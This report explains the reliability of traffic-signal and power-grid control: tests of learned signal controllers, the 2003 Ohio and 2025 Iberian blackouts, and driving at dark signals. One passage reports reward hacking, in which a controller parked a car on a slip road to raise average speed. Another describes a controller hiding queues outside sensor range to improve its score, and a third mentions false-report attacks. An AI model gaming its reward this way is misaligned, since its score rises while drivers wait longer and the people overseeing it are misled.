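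A hard constraint does guarantee that side-street drivers get a turn. If the main road's maximum green is 74 seconds, the controller must then serve anyone waiting on the side street, whatever its reward. The side-street driver waits at most a minute and a half. In a 90-second cycle, 37 cars leave the main road and one leaves the side street, compared with 45 from the main road if it kept its green throughout. The Georgia Tech team already enforces minimum greens and clearance times by blocking any action that would break them. A maximum green could work the same way, and the agency would know in advance how many fewer cars would get through.

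Reward hacking is when software scores well on its stated reward while defeating the reward's purpose. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example in which the software learned to drive a car rather than control a signal. The goal was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. The car stopped on a motorway slip road and stayed there, which kept traffic on the motorway fast and trapped everyone behind it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) also used speed as the reward in place of journey time, and found that the harm appeared abruptly as the model's capacity grew. Good behaviour in a small controller is therefore weak evidence that a larger one with the same reward will behave well.

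### Traffic unlike the training data

Even with a sensible reward, a controller learns only about the traffic in its training data. The Georgia Tech team trained one model on a single pattern of trips through the intersection and a second on three patterns. They compared both with actuated control whose timings they optimised separately for each test pattern.

The gains of 11 to 31 percent mentioned earlier came from tests on the traffic pattern that both models had trained on. The team then tested both models on the pattern least like the first model's training traffic. The first model did worse than actuated control for eastbound cars going straight or turning left, where demand had changed most. The second model still did better than actuated control for most movements, but not for the two quiet left turns. Its more varied training helped, but it needed about 1,250 simulated hours to settle,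 compared with fewer than 500 for the first model.

These tests changed where people were going but left the road open. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) simulated incidents that blocked lanes. They used five road networks: an artificial grid and four layouts from Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany. Two incidents were placed at random in each simulated hour. Drivers who became aware of an incident could take another route, and those close to it slowed down and changed lanes.

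The team compared four learned controllers with the networks' fixed plans and some simple rules. The table shows two of the learned designs. Independent learners each run one intersection without sharing information. In the hierarchical design, regional controllers set goals for local ones. The greedy rule gives the green light to the phase with the most approaching cars.

| Average travel time in seconds, without → with incidents | Fixed plan | Greedy rule | Independent learners | Hierarchical learners |
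|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid, 16 intersections | 205 → 214 | 145 → 161 | 146 → 192 | 216 → 234 |
| Cologne corridor, 3 intersections | 76 → 117 | 135 → 158 | 92 → 150 | 88 → 127 |
| Ingolstadt region, 21 intersections | 295 → 309 | 302 → 334 | 243 → 263 | 253 → 282 |

No design did best everywhere. In the Ingolstadt region, trips during incidents were 15 percent shorter with independent learners than with the fixed plan. On the grid, the same learners matched the greedy rule in normal traffic but were 19 percent slower during incidents. In the Cologne corridor, the fixed plan beat all four learned controllers with or without incidents. These figures overstate the learned controllers' performance, since each one's result comes from its best stretch of training.

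In another test, the team trained controllers without incidents, stopped the learning, and then introduced incidents. Some increase in travel time is unavoidable when lanes close, but on the grid it rose by 61 percent under the independent learners, compared with only 11 percent under the greedy rule.

Including incidents in the training did not reliably make controllers better at handling them. In many cases, controllers trained without incidents handled them better than those trained with them. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the controllers trained with incidents were fitted too closely to particular ones. They concluded that current methods were not ready for reliable use on real streets.

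### Missing and false sensor readings

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, simulated sensor failures using scenarios based on traffic in the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. They replaced the readings from the west, or from both west and east, with zeros. This made those approaches look empty, so a controller would have little reason to give them a green light.

The table gives average travel times for one traffic dataset from each city. CoLight is a learned controller, and MaxPressure is a fixed formula that favours movements with long queues before the intersection and short ones after it.

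| Average travel time in seconds | A quarter of sensors missing | Half missing | Half missing, readings reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, fixed plan | 428 | 428 | Not needed |
| Jinan, MaxPressure | 352 | 1,060 | 432 |
| Jinan, CoLight | 343 | 699 | 649 |
| Hangzhou, fixed plan | 496 | 496 | Not needed |
| Hangzhou, MaxPressure | 530 | 1,187 | 440 |
| Hangzhou, CoLight | 418 | 625 | 415 |

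With half the sensors missing, MaxPressure and CoLight both did much worse than a fixed plan, which uses no sensors. MaxPressure, which involves no learning, was affected more than CoLight, so the weakness comes from relying on sensors, whatever the decision rule.

The last column shows the effect of MDRC, software that estimates missing readings for the controller from the remaining sensors and recent traffic. Across the sensor-loss tests, it cut travel time by an average of 12.75 percent compared with an earlier method. In Hangzhou, travel times with MDRC were shorter under both controllers than under the fixed plan. In Jinan, CoLight was still about 50 percent slower than the fixed plan, so an agency would have done better to switch to that plan.

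Both remedies depend on someone or something noticing the fault. Li and colleagues assume that separate software has already flagged the bad readings. Boston's broken detectors, described earlier, went undiscovered, which suggests that this assumption isn't always safe.

A controller can also fail when its sensors work perfectly but cover too little road. Turning lanes near an intersection are often short, and a queue can extend back past them, where lane detectors no longer count it. In the later *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) warn that a controller that minimises only the measured queues may hold cars upstream, outside the counted area, which would improve its score without shortening drivers' waits.

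Their own controller also counts stopped cars further back. It uses machine learning to predict how traffic would respond to different signal plans, then searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome. In simulated incidents, travel time was 13 percent lower than under MaxPressure with the same extra measurements. When the team replaced the learned predictions with those of conventional traffic models, travel time rose by 31 to 34 percent, so the gain did not come from better sensing alone. However, the simulated controller knew where every incident was and how many lanes it blocked as soon as it began, whereas a real control room might take several minutes to find out.

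Some controllers rely on reports that vehicles send to the signal. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) warns that attackers can manipulate these controllers' decisions by sending false reports.

### Mistakes that spread between intersections

If each intersection's reward covers only its own traffic, a controller can score well by moving congestion to the next intersection. For example, a controller rewarded for departures gets no reward for holding cars back from a crowded road ahead.

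This matters most when a neighbouring signal fails. Cars get through a dark intersection more slowly, but the surrounding signals keep sending it the same number of cars, so the queue grows until it blocks their intersections too. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2024) simulated four dark signals among 49 on Manhattan's Upper East Side in *MalLight*. Under one conventional control rule, the four intersections together handled 348 fewer vehicles in an hour, and the number of completed trips across the network fell by 578.

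MalLight is a learned controller that adjusts the working signals around a failed one. In its basic form, each intersection's reward is minus its "pressure", the difference between the queues on its incoming and outgoing lanes. MalLight also subtracts the pressure at the failed intersection, with more weight for intersections closer to it by road. A neighbouring signal can then improve its reward by holding some cars back, even though its own queue grows.

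In a simulation of 16 intersections in Hangzhou with one dark signal, traffic through the dark intersection fell by 13 percent with MalLight, 25.3 percent with the next-best method and 42.8 percent with independent learners. Without the shared reward, the drop with MalLight was 30.9 percent, so most of the benefit came from that reward.

The advantage was smaller in the New York simulation, where MalLight lost 6.5 percent at the dark intersections and MaxPressure lost 9.5 percent. MalLight needs enough neighbouring signals to be working. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of dark signals in this simulation, losses rose steeply once about 15 of the 49 were dark, so the method would help least in a widespread power cut. It also requires detectors at a dark intersection to keep working, which is doubtful if the power is out. The simulator didn't realistically reproduce jams at dark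 signals, so the team used simulated collisions to create them.

All the intersections under MalLight share one trained model. This reduces the training needed, but a flaw in the model would affect every signal that uses it, a possible common-cause failure. In 2025 tests by Nguyen and colleagues, another design with a single shared rule performed steadily on the uniform grid but poorly in Cologne and Ingolstadt, where intersections differ more.

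### From the simulator to the street

A controller can also exploit or depend on features of a simulator that real streets lack. The Georgia Tech simulation, for instance, modelled a hypothetical intersection with no right turns and used the simulator's standard driver behaviour without adjusting it to local traffic, so the controller's gains over actuated control can't be used as a forecast for any particular street.

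Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences matter in *Sim2Signal*. They trained controllers in one simulated environment and moved them to another that stood in for the real street. They then changed one thing at a time, which was either the sensing, how signals carried out commands, how traffic behaved, or the agency's goals. They used ten road networks from five places in the United States, Germany and China.

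Every kind of change made the controllers perform worse. The most damaging was a delay between a command and the change of lights. The team set this delay at 20 to 60 seconds to represent signals that count down before switching. On a saturated road where one car leaves every 2 seconds, 20 cars will have gone by the time the lights respond to a command with a 40-second delay, so the controller has in effect chosen a phase for traffic that is no longer there.

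Failed sensors had the smallest typical effect of the sensing problems in these tests, which seems to conflict with the results from Jinan and Hangzhou. This may be because Rafi and colleagues disabled detectors lane by lane at random, so detectors in other lanes on the same road could still pick up a queue, while Li and colleagues removed sensing from entire approaches.

The team also tried 18 ways of reducing the damage. Predicting what traffic would look like when the lights changed worked well for delayed commands. The other remedies were much less dependable. One that helped on one network could do harm on another, and in some cases every remedy made the controller perform worse than it did without any. An agency would therefore have to test a remedy on its own network. The benchmark covers only vehicles, so it doesn't measure the effects on pedestrians.

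Li and colleagues ran a hardware trial at a working intersection in an unnamed city, the closest thing to a street test in this research. Four roadside radars sent data to a computer running a control algorithm called FuzzyLight, which recommended phases to a commercial signal controller. Over 9.16 hours, the system produced a decision in 99.79 percent of 32,389 one-second cycles, missing about 70, and never recommended a phase outside the signal's plan. The commercial controller still enforced the phase and timing limits.

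This shows that the equipment can work together fast enough. The team timed MDRC's reconstruction of missing readings separately, and it took about 28 milliseconds. They tested its accuracy by hiding half the channels in an hour of recorded data from real detectors. They reported no travel times from the street, so the trial provides no evidence that drivers waited less.

Field evidence on learned controllers may exist elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper whose title describes FuzzyLight as working "in real cities", but Nguyen and colleagues wrote the same year that reinforcement learning remained "largely undeployed" in real urban networks. The street results from San Anselmo and Beijing described earlier don't settle whether such evidence exists, because the timings there may not come from a learned rule.

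## How can a control-room fault become a regional blackout?

A control-room fault can lead to a regional blackout if it stops operators from noticing a smaller failure on the grid while they could still contain it. When a line or power station disconnects, the equipment still running has to make up for it. If the strain is too great, protective relays disconnect that equipment too, and the failure spreads. Engineers call this a cascading failure.

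In August 2003, alarm software failed in Ohio, so operators did not notice the start of a cascade for most of an hour, and about 50 million people lost power. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after voltage rose too fast for operators to correct by hand. Investigators did not attribute either blackout to AI.

### A cascade on three lines

Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can safely carry 500 megawatts (MW). Power divides among lines according to their electrical properties, so these three carry equal shares, and operators can't simply choose a different split.

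| Lines in service | Flow on each line, 900 MW of demand | Flow on each line, 1,200 MW of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 MW | 400 MW |
| 2 | 450 MW | 600 MW, over the limit |
| 1 | 900 MW, over the limit | 1,200 MW, over the limit |

On a hot afternoon with 1,200 MW of demand, lightning disconnects one line. Its 400 MW moves to the other two at once, which puts each of them 100 MW over its limit. The wires heat up, expand and sag until one line touches a tree or a relay disconnects it to prevent damage. The last line must then carry all 1,200 MW, so its relay disconnects it too, and the city loses power.

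If the city needs 900 MW, nobody there would notice the lightning strike, because the two remaining lines can carry 450 MW each. But losing another line would now cause a blackout, so operators have to cut the flow to 500 MW, which one line could carry alone. They can start generators in the city or, if there are none, disconnect 400 MW of demand. In 2003, North American operators had 30 minutes to restore this kind of margin, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). They could do so only if they knew they had lost a line.

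### Ohio, August 14, 2003

FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, relied on software that alerted operators when a line disconnected or a reading went out of range. At about 2:14 p.m. this software stalled. Operators could still look up measurements, but they received no new alarms, and the system had no way to alert them that the alarm software had failed.

The main server failed at 2:41. The backup server took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the servers by 3:08. The alarms still weren't working, but the staff didn't check this with the control room.

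Meanwhile, the area was losing its main high-voltage lines. The Task Force reconstructed how heavily loaded each one was when it disconnected.

| Time | Line | Load as a share of its emergency limit | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05 p.m. | Chamberlin–Harding | 44% | Tree contact |
| 3:32 p.m. | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Tree contact |
| 3:41 p.m. | Star–South Canton | 93% | Tree contact |
| 4:05 p.m. | Sammis–Star | About 120% | Relay responding to overload and low voltage |

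FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to the first three lines that failed, so those lines failed while the power they carried was still within their limits. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, as in the three-line example.

FirstEnergy's operators did get clues by telephone. At 2:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the operators had no alarm for it. More calls followed, and three of the four lines were out of service by about 3:42, when an operator told the computer staff that the system didn't seem to be updating. The alarms had stopped nearly an hour and a half earlier.

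The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have provided a second check. Its software for calculating the state of the grid had been giving poor results since 12:15 because it lacked the correct status of a line. To fix this, an analyst switched off the software's automatic runs, then forgot to switch them back on. The software was not fully back in service until 4:04, two minutes before the cascade spread beyond Ohio's control.

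By then more than a dozen lower-voltage lines had begun to fail under the extra load. The Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about a fortieth of the demand that eventually lost power, could have prevented the wider blackout if done before the Sammis–Star line disconnected.

After the Sammis–Star line disconnected, power for northern Ohio surged along longer routes through Michigan, Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. Many relays on those routes detect a short circuit by its high current and low voltage. An extreme overload can produce similar readings, so relays disconnected lines that had no short circuit. Generators then shut down automatically to prevent damage. By 4:13, about seven minutes after the Sammis–Star line disconnected, more than 500 generating units had stopped.

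The blackout reached eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling power cuts for more than a week.

FirstEnergy's alarms failed without the operators knowing. The lines did fault when they touched trees, but they went out one at a time, over about an hour. With working alarms, the operators would have had a chance to respond in that time.

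Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout, however. The Task Force also blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid, its inadequate tree trimming, and weak support from regional coordinators. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the North American reliability organisation NERC's own investigation, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and said that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose", because people and organisations had made the decisions that left the grid exposed.

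### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

The official European investigation of the Iberian blackout ended in March 2026. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, had set up a 49-member panel led by experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout had not affected. Spain's grid operator and energy regulator also had members on the panel, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The panel looked for technical causes and did not assign legal responsibility.

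It found that high voltage had caused the grid to fail. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, and an excess raises the voltage. Generators can absorb the excess, as can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid when needed.

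April 28 was sunny. On sunny days, solar panels on local networks meet much of the nearby demand, so the main transmission lines carry less power and voltage tends to rise (UKERC, *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, 2026).

Power and voltage began oscillating at 12:03 p.m. and again at 12:19 p.m. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports between their countries and reconnected lines in Spain, which calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage. During spells of low voltage caused by the oscillations, operators had also disconnected some of the shunt reactors they would soon need.

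Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's 472-page report, gives the sequence that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 MW |
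| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, with the loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The first reductions in output raised the voltage because many of Spain's renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced. For example, a solar plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 units at 50 MW, and none if it disconnects. The reactive power it no longer absorbs stays on the grid and pushes the voltage up, however high the voltage already is.

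Rising voltage then made other plants disconnect. Those plants had been helping to absorb reactive power, so without them the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The failure in the three-line example spreads through excess power on the wires, but in Spain it spread through excess voltage, which the lines were carrying too little power to hold down.

Spain had left little room for such a rise. Its rules let the 400-kilovolt (kV) network reach 435 kV at times, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Spanish generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the margin between the highest permitted voltage and the point where a plant could disconnect was 5 kV at most. Some plants disconnected even earlier because their protection settings were too low or had no time delay. As with a wrongly configured card in a conflict monitor, the device works but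 applies the wrong limit.

#### Who should have held the voltage down?

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the power companies disagreed about this. Red Eléctrica (2025) said that its own reactors and capacitors had worked correctly and that some generators had not absorbed the reactive power the rules required. It argued that shunt reactors are fixed devices that can't replace generators' continuous response to voltage.

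The panel's findings support part of that defence. Several large conventional generators reached their required reactive output less than 75 percent of the time. Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions* notes that both the Spanish government and Red Eléctrica identified a thermal plant in the south, where voltage control mattered most, as one of the worst performers.

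But Red Eléctrica also had equipment that it could not use in time. According to ENTSO-E's briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to decide on each further connection and carry it out manually. Power Magazine reports that the panel's simulations showed that more reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade.

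Spain's energy regulator, the National Commission on Markets and Competition (CNMC), opened cases against many companies, but said that its allegations did not in themselves mean that any of them had caused the blackout (González, *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*, April 2026). By December 2026 it had calculated the first penalties, which were for minor infringements (El Español, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*, 2026).

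#### What automatic protection did

Overvoltage relays protected individual generators from damage by disconnecting them, but the grid needed their power. Once frequency began to fall, automatic load shedding disconnected customers in Spain and Portugal. The load shedding worked as designed, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, not for high voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

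Protective relays kept the blackout from spreading across Europe. When the Iberian grid fell out of sync with the rest of Europe's, they disconnected the alternating-current lines to France, and only a small area of southern France briefly lost power.

Restarting Spain's grid took until about 4 a.m. the next day. Crews used power from France and Morocco and tried to restart isolated areas from local power stations, but several of these attempts failed. According to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, the regulator later warned that nobody had ever fully tested Spain's restoration process.

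#### What investigators ruled out

A Spanish government committee found no sign, at Red Eléctrica or the power plants it examined, that a cyberattack had caused the April blackout. Its investigators analysed 133 gigabytes of data, according to Modern Power Systems. But they found weak or badly configured security measures that could expose networks to future attacks, the energy minister said in PV Tech's *Investigation finds renewables not responsible for Spain’s April blackout*.

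The European panel also tested whether Spain had too little inertia, the energy stored in large spinning generators, which slows changes in frequency. In its simulations, Iberia would have fallen out of step even with much higher inertia.

UKERC, a British energy research centre, also rejects the claim that too much renewable energy caused the collapse. Renewable plants did contribute through their fixed settings. They can control voltage, but Spain's rules had not required them to. The causes in ENTSO-E's summary include oscillations, poor voltage control and disconnecting generators, but not AI.

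### What does machine learning do in control rooms?

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools that ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, had in service in August 2025. One predicted how much charge the grid's batteries would hold, and the other predicted demand from large customers that can vary their use. Both forecast up to a week ahead and updated every hour. Staff used them to analyse problems in the electricity market.

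ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. Most of these errors came from bad data entering the software that schedules generators. ERCOT's existing checks followed fixed rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

Using AI to advise operators was still only a possibility. ERCOT suggested that machine learning might trace the source of oscillations or speed up the calculations that test whether the grid could survive a fault, and that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might recommend load shedding in an emergency. But it warned that large language models had little training on power systems and were not reliable enough for critical uses without expert oversight. None of the current uses that ERCOT described let a trained model operate grid equipment directly.

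A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied machine learning partly as a way to handle data overload and the mental load on operators. Kroposki (2025), who directs a power systems centre at a US national laboratory, pointed out in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* that even ordinary weather can set off many alarms. The paper presents generative AI as a new control-room tool.

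The evidence from Texas covers one operator in mid-2025, and others may have gone further since. In Europe, the panel's main recommendations of March 2026 were for more use of conventional automation, such as connecting shunt reactors automatically. A voltage threshold and a timer can do this without a trained model.

### Which old faults could AI reduce, repeat or hide?

In a storm, a single line failure may set off hundreds of alarms. Software that grouped them by likely cause could help an operator find the failed line sooner. It could also hide an important alarm by ranking it low, especially if the alarm was unlike any in its training data, so operators would still need access to the full list.

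FirstEnergy had the opposite problem, which could easily have recurred with machine learning. An AI assistant that relied on the stalled alarm program would have had no line failures to report and might have described the afternoon as quiet. It would have been simpler and more effective to have the system send itself a test alarm every minute and a separate device sound a buzzer when one failed to arrive. Operators would then have known about the fault by about 2:15.

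Software that fills in missing data could make such a fault harder to see. MDRC fills in missing data from failed traffic sensors. If a grid tool did the same for a substation that had stopped reporting, its estimates would probably look normal because the grid usually runs normally. Operators could overlook a line failure there unless the display clearly separated estimates from measurements.

In Spain, a tool that only gave advice would have had to give it early, because operators had just 22 seconds between the Granada disconnection and the moment Iberia began to lose synchronism. Advice during the oscillations, when they still had ten minutes or more, might have helped them see that damping the oscillations would leave the voltage high and too few shunt reactors connected. It is doubtful that a trained model would have foreseen this. According to ENTSO-E, no earlier blackout on the continental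 European grid had involved a cascade of this kind, so the grid's records contained no example to learn from.

A learned controller that operated equipment directly could have acted within seconds, but it might also have made the operators' mistake faster. If its reward covered only oscillations, its training would have favored reducing exports and reconnecting lines, even if that left too little room for the voltage to rise. Operators would also have less practice at intervening, a problem discussed in a later section.

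Software may be most useful in the months before an emergency, when it could compare each power plant's response to voltage with what the rules require and flag plants that fall short or disconnect too early. Much of this needs only good records and ordinary statistics, though machine learning could help estimate the output of rooftop solar panels that operators can't monitor. Someone would still have to act on the findings. UKERC notes that Red Eléctrica had identified the lack of voltage control at renewable plants before the blackout and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

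## What do drivers do when traffic signals go dark?

When a signal goes dark, drivers have to work out among themselves who goes first. In many US states, the law requires everyone to stop and take turns. In Britain, nobody has priority and drivers must proceed with care. Traffic usually keeps moving, but a busy intersection can lose a third or more of its capacity, and queues grow until the signal comes back.

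When cars collide at a dark signal, one usually hits the side of another. It is much less clear how much a dark signal raises the risk of a crash. A large study in California found slightly fewer crashes in counties where utilities had cut the power, but it couldn't isolate the crashes at dark intersections.

### Who goes first?

The Washington State Legislature's *Nonfunctioning signal lights* (1999) is a law that makes a dark signal an all-way stop. Every driver must stop, then yield under the ordinary right-of-way rules. Minnesota has the same rule, and The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Traffic lights out?* (2024) explains that the first driver to arrive goes first. If two arrive together, the one on the right goes first, but two drivers facing each other can go at the same time.

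Washington's law also covers a signal that is dark on only one approach, which can happen if a lamp burns out without tripping the conflict monitor. A driver on that approach can't see the lamps facing the other roads, and so can't tell whether cross traffic has a green light.

*Traffic-control signals; malfunction* (New York State Senate, 2014) requires the same stop in New York, unless a police officer directs the driver to proceed. Washington extends this exception to directions from flaggers and firefighters. Neither law mentions the volunteers who sometimes direct traffic in long outages, whom the next section discusses.

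The rule for dark signals varies across the United States. The Connecticut Conference of Municipalities (2021) told police that Connecticut had no regulation requiring drivers to stop at one. A driver from New York could therefore enter Connecticut expecting other drivers to stop when they had no specific duty to.

Under Rule 176 of *The Official Highway Code*, drivers in Britain should treat failed lights as an unmarked junction and proceed "with great care". Not everyone has to stop, but no road has priority at an unmarked junction, so a driver on the main road can't assume that someone on a side road will wait.

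A driver who reaches a dark signal on an empty main road late at night must stop in Washington, but in Britain can slow down, check the side road and continue. When cars are waiting on all four sides, the American rule sets the order in which they go, while drivers in Britain have to work it out among themselves.

Hong Kong's official advice resembles Britain's. The Hong Kong Transport Department tells drivers to slow down, stop if necessary, and treat the junction as one without signals. But CLIC's *What should drivers and pedestrians do*, a legal information page for the public, notes that no law covers the situation and lists what people generally accept as good practice: everyone should stop, traffic from a minor road should give way to the major road, and drivers should always give way to a vehicle on their right.

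Those practices can conflict. Suppose a driver on the major road stops at the same time as a driver on the minor road to the right. The major-road driver should give way because the other car is on the right, and the minor-road driver should give way because the other car is on the major road. If both give way, neither moves until one waves the other through.

### Do drivers know the rule?

Officials and driving instructors often complain that drivers don't know or follow the rule. After storms in central New York, a regional director of the state's transportation department said some drivers had apparently forgotten that a dark signal is a four-way stop, according to WAER's *Back to the basics* (2024). A St. Paul resident wrote to The Minnesota Star Tribune that she was surprised by how many drivers went straight through the dark signals in her neighbourhood.

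One possible reason is lack of practice. Fraser Valley News Network's *Traffic Lights Not Working* suggests this explanation for drivers in British Columbia, who must also stop at a failed signal but rarely encounter one. Load shedding has given South African drivers far more practice, but Eugene Herbert, who runs a driver training company there, told BusinessLIVE (2021) that many drivers did not treat dark signals as four-way stops and that this caused chaos.

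Practice may therefore not be enough, but all of this evidence is weak. None of the complaints includes a count of how many drivers stopped and how many didn't, and people remember the one car that sped through an intersection better than the fifty that stopped. An observer with a video camera could count both.

Wallace, Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two common reactions in *Guidelines for Traffic Signal Energy Back-Up Systems* (2009). Some drivers on the main road assume they have the right of way and don't stop, while others treat the signal as an all-way stop. Either reaction can work if everyone shares it. Mixing them is dangerous because a side-road driver who has stopped and waited for a turn may pull out in front of a main-road driver who doesn't intend to stop.

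The Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute team also read police reports of crashes at dark signals in New York State. Few drivers said they hadn't known they were entering an intersection without working lights, but many said they had been confused about who had the right of way. The researchers caution that what drivers told police after a crash may not match what they saw or did.

Some drivers may not see a dark signal at all, especially at night, though a signal flashing red on battery power would be visible. In August 2024, two vehicles collided before sunrise at an intersection in St. Paul where the lights were out, and a man riding in a transit van died. The Minnesota Star Tribune cites the crash as an example of this danger but doesn't report what either driver saw.

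### How much traffic can get through?

Even if everyone follows the rule, an all-way stop is slower than a working signal. The capacity of a lane at a signal is its saturation flow, the rate at which queued cars leave while the light is green, multiplied by the share of time the light is green. If one car leaves every 2 seconds, the saturation flow is 1,800 cars an hour. A lane with 30 seconds of green in a 75-second cycle can then serve

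1,800 × 30/75 = 720 cars an hour.

A green light lets a line of cars follow one another through. At an all-way stop, each driver has to stop at the front, check the other roads and start again. Wu (2000), a traffic engineer at Ruhr University in Bochum, Germany, calculated that an all-way stop with one lane on each approach can handle at most 1,500 to 1,900 cars an hour in total. If the traffic is split equally among four approaches, each can handle 375 to 475 cars an hour.

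Real intersections can handle far fewer vehicles. For *Capacity at All-Way Stop Control Intersections*, Al-Kaisy and Doruk (2023) filmed a single-lane intersection in Bozeman, Montana, for four days and measured a total capacity of 400 to 1,400 vehicles an hour, or only 100 to 350 for each approach. The site's many pedestrians probably account for much of the difference, since cars have to wait while people cross.

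Suppose 600 cars an hour arrive in one lane at an intersection. With the signal working, the lane can handle 720 cars an hour, so the queue clears. If the signal goes dark and the lane can handle only 450, which is near the upper end of Wu's range, the queue grows by 150 cars every hour.

| One lane, 600 cars arriving an hour | Signal working | Signal dark |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 720 an hour | 450 an hour |
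| Change in the queue | None that lasts | Grows by 150 an hour |
| Queue after one hour | A few cars at each red | 150 cars |
| Wait for the next car to join | Usually under a minute | 20 minutes |

A queue of 150 cars, at 25 feet per car, is about 0.7 miles long, enough to block other intersections. When the power returns, the signal can serve 720 cars an hour, but 600 an hour are still arriving, so the queue shrinks by only 120 cars an hour. A one-hour outage therefore causes delays for another hour and a quarter.

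If only 400 cars an hour arrived, no lasting queue would form and drivers would lose little time. The same outage can therefore cause a minor delay at noon and a long jam at 5 p.m. At Bozeman's best rate of 350 cars an hour for each approach, the queue would grow by 250 cars an hour if 600 arrived each hour.

Wu found that adding separate left-turn lanes raised the whole intersection's maximum to only 1,800 to 1,950 cars an hour, and helped significantly only when traffic was unevenly split between the roads. These figures are for ordinary stop signs. An intersection with a dark signal could easily handle fewer cars, because some drivers hesitate and others don't know the rule.

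### Two dark intersections in Memphis

Traffic researchers can't switch off the signals at a busy intersection, so they have to wait for a power cut. Sarker, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Beacon*, studied one in Memphis, Tennessee, on July 19, 2023. They had video of two intersections on Walnut Grove Road, a major route, from noon to 1 p.m. and from 5 to 6 p.m. From the recordings, they noted by hand when each vehicle reached the front of its lane, which lane it came from and which it left by.

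The dark intersections handled between 1,983 and 2,453 vehicles an hour, so drivers can keep a large volume of traffic moving without signals. The highest figure, about one vehicle every 1.5 seconds, is well above Wu's maximum for single-lane approaches, but the two are consistent because more lanes let more cars cross at once.

The researchers then used traffic simulation software to estimate how long drivers would have waited with and without signals. They recorded the signals' timings after power returned and simulated the same traffic under those timings.

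| Intersection with Walnut Grove Road | Vehicles recorded in the hour | Simulated average wait, signals working | Simulated average wait, signals dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodlett Street, noon | 1,983 | 17.8 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Goodlett Street, 5 p.m. | 2,453 | 16.5 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Mendenhall Road, noon | 2,033 | 46.6 seconds | 16.4 seconds |
| Mendenhall Road, 5 p.m. | 2,342 | 48.1 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

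In all four cases, drivers waited less when the signals were dark. Sarker and colleagues conclude that drivers who organise themselves can outperform signals with preset timings, especially in light or moderate traffic. This is plausible in light traffic, since a red light can make drivers wait when no one is crossing.

But these waits were simulated, not measured on the street. The dataset records when a car reached the front of its lane, not when it joined the queue, so it can't show how long drivers waited. It also doesn't track vehicles continuously, so it can't show how many drivers made a full stop. The simulated drivers followed the software's standard rules for keeping a safe distance. Their average wait at Goodlett Street was 2 seconds, which leaves little time to stop and take turns, so the simulated cars probably moved through more smoothly than cars would at a real all-way stop.

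The comparison also put the signals at a disadvantage. The timings recorded at Mendenhall Road add up to a cycle of 277 seconds, more than four and a half minutes, and the simulation repeated them without adjusting to traffic. A shorter cycle, or one that responded to traffic, might have narrowed the gap.

In separate simulations, the team increased the afternoon traffic at the dark Goodlett Street intersection. The average wait rose from under 1 second to 6.5 seconds with 25 percent more traffic, and to 63 seconds with 50 percent more. The queue calculation predicts this pattern, with little delay below capacity and rapidly growing delay above it. The researchers did not report how the working signal would have handled these larger volumes, where it would be most likely to outperform the dark intersection.

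They also simulated self-driving vehicles trained to coordinate at a dark intersection, and the vehicles often cut waits further. Real robotaxis had serious trouble with dark signals in San Francisco, as described later in this report.

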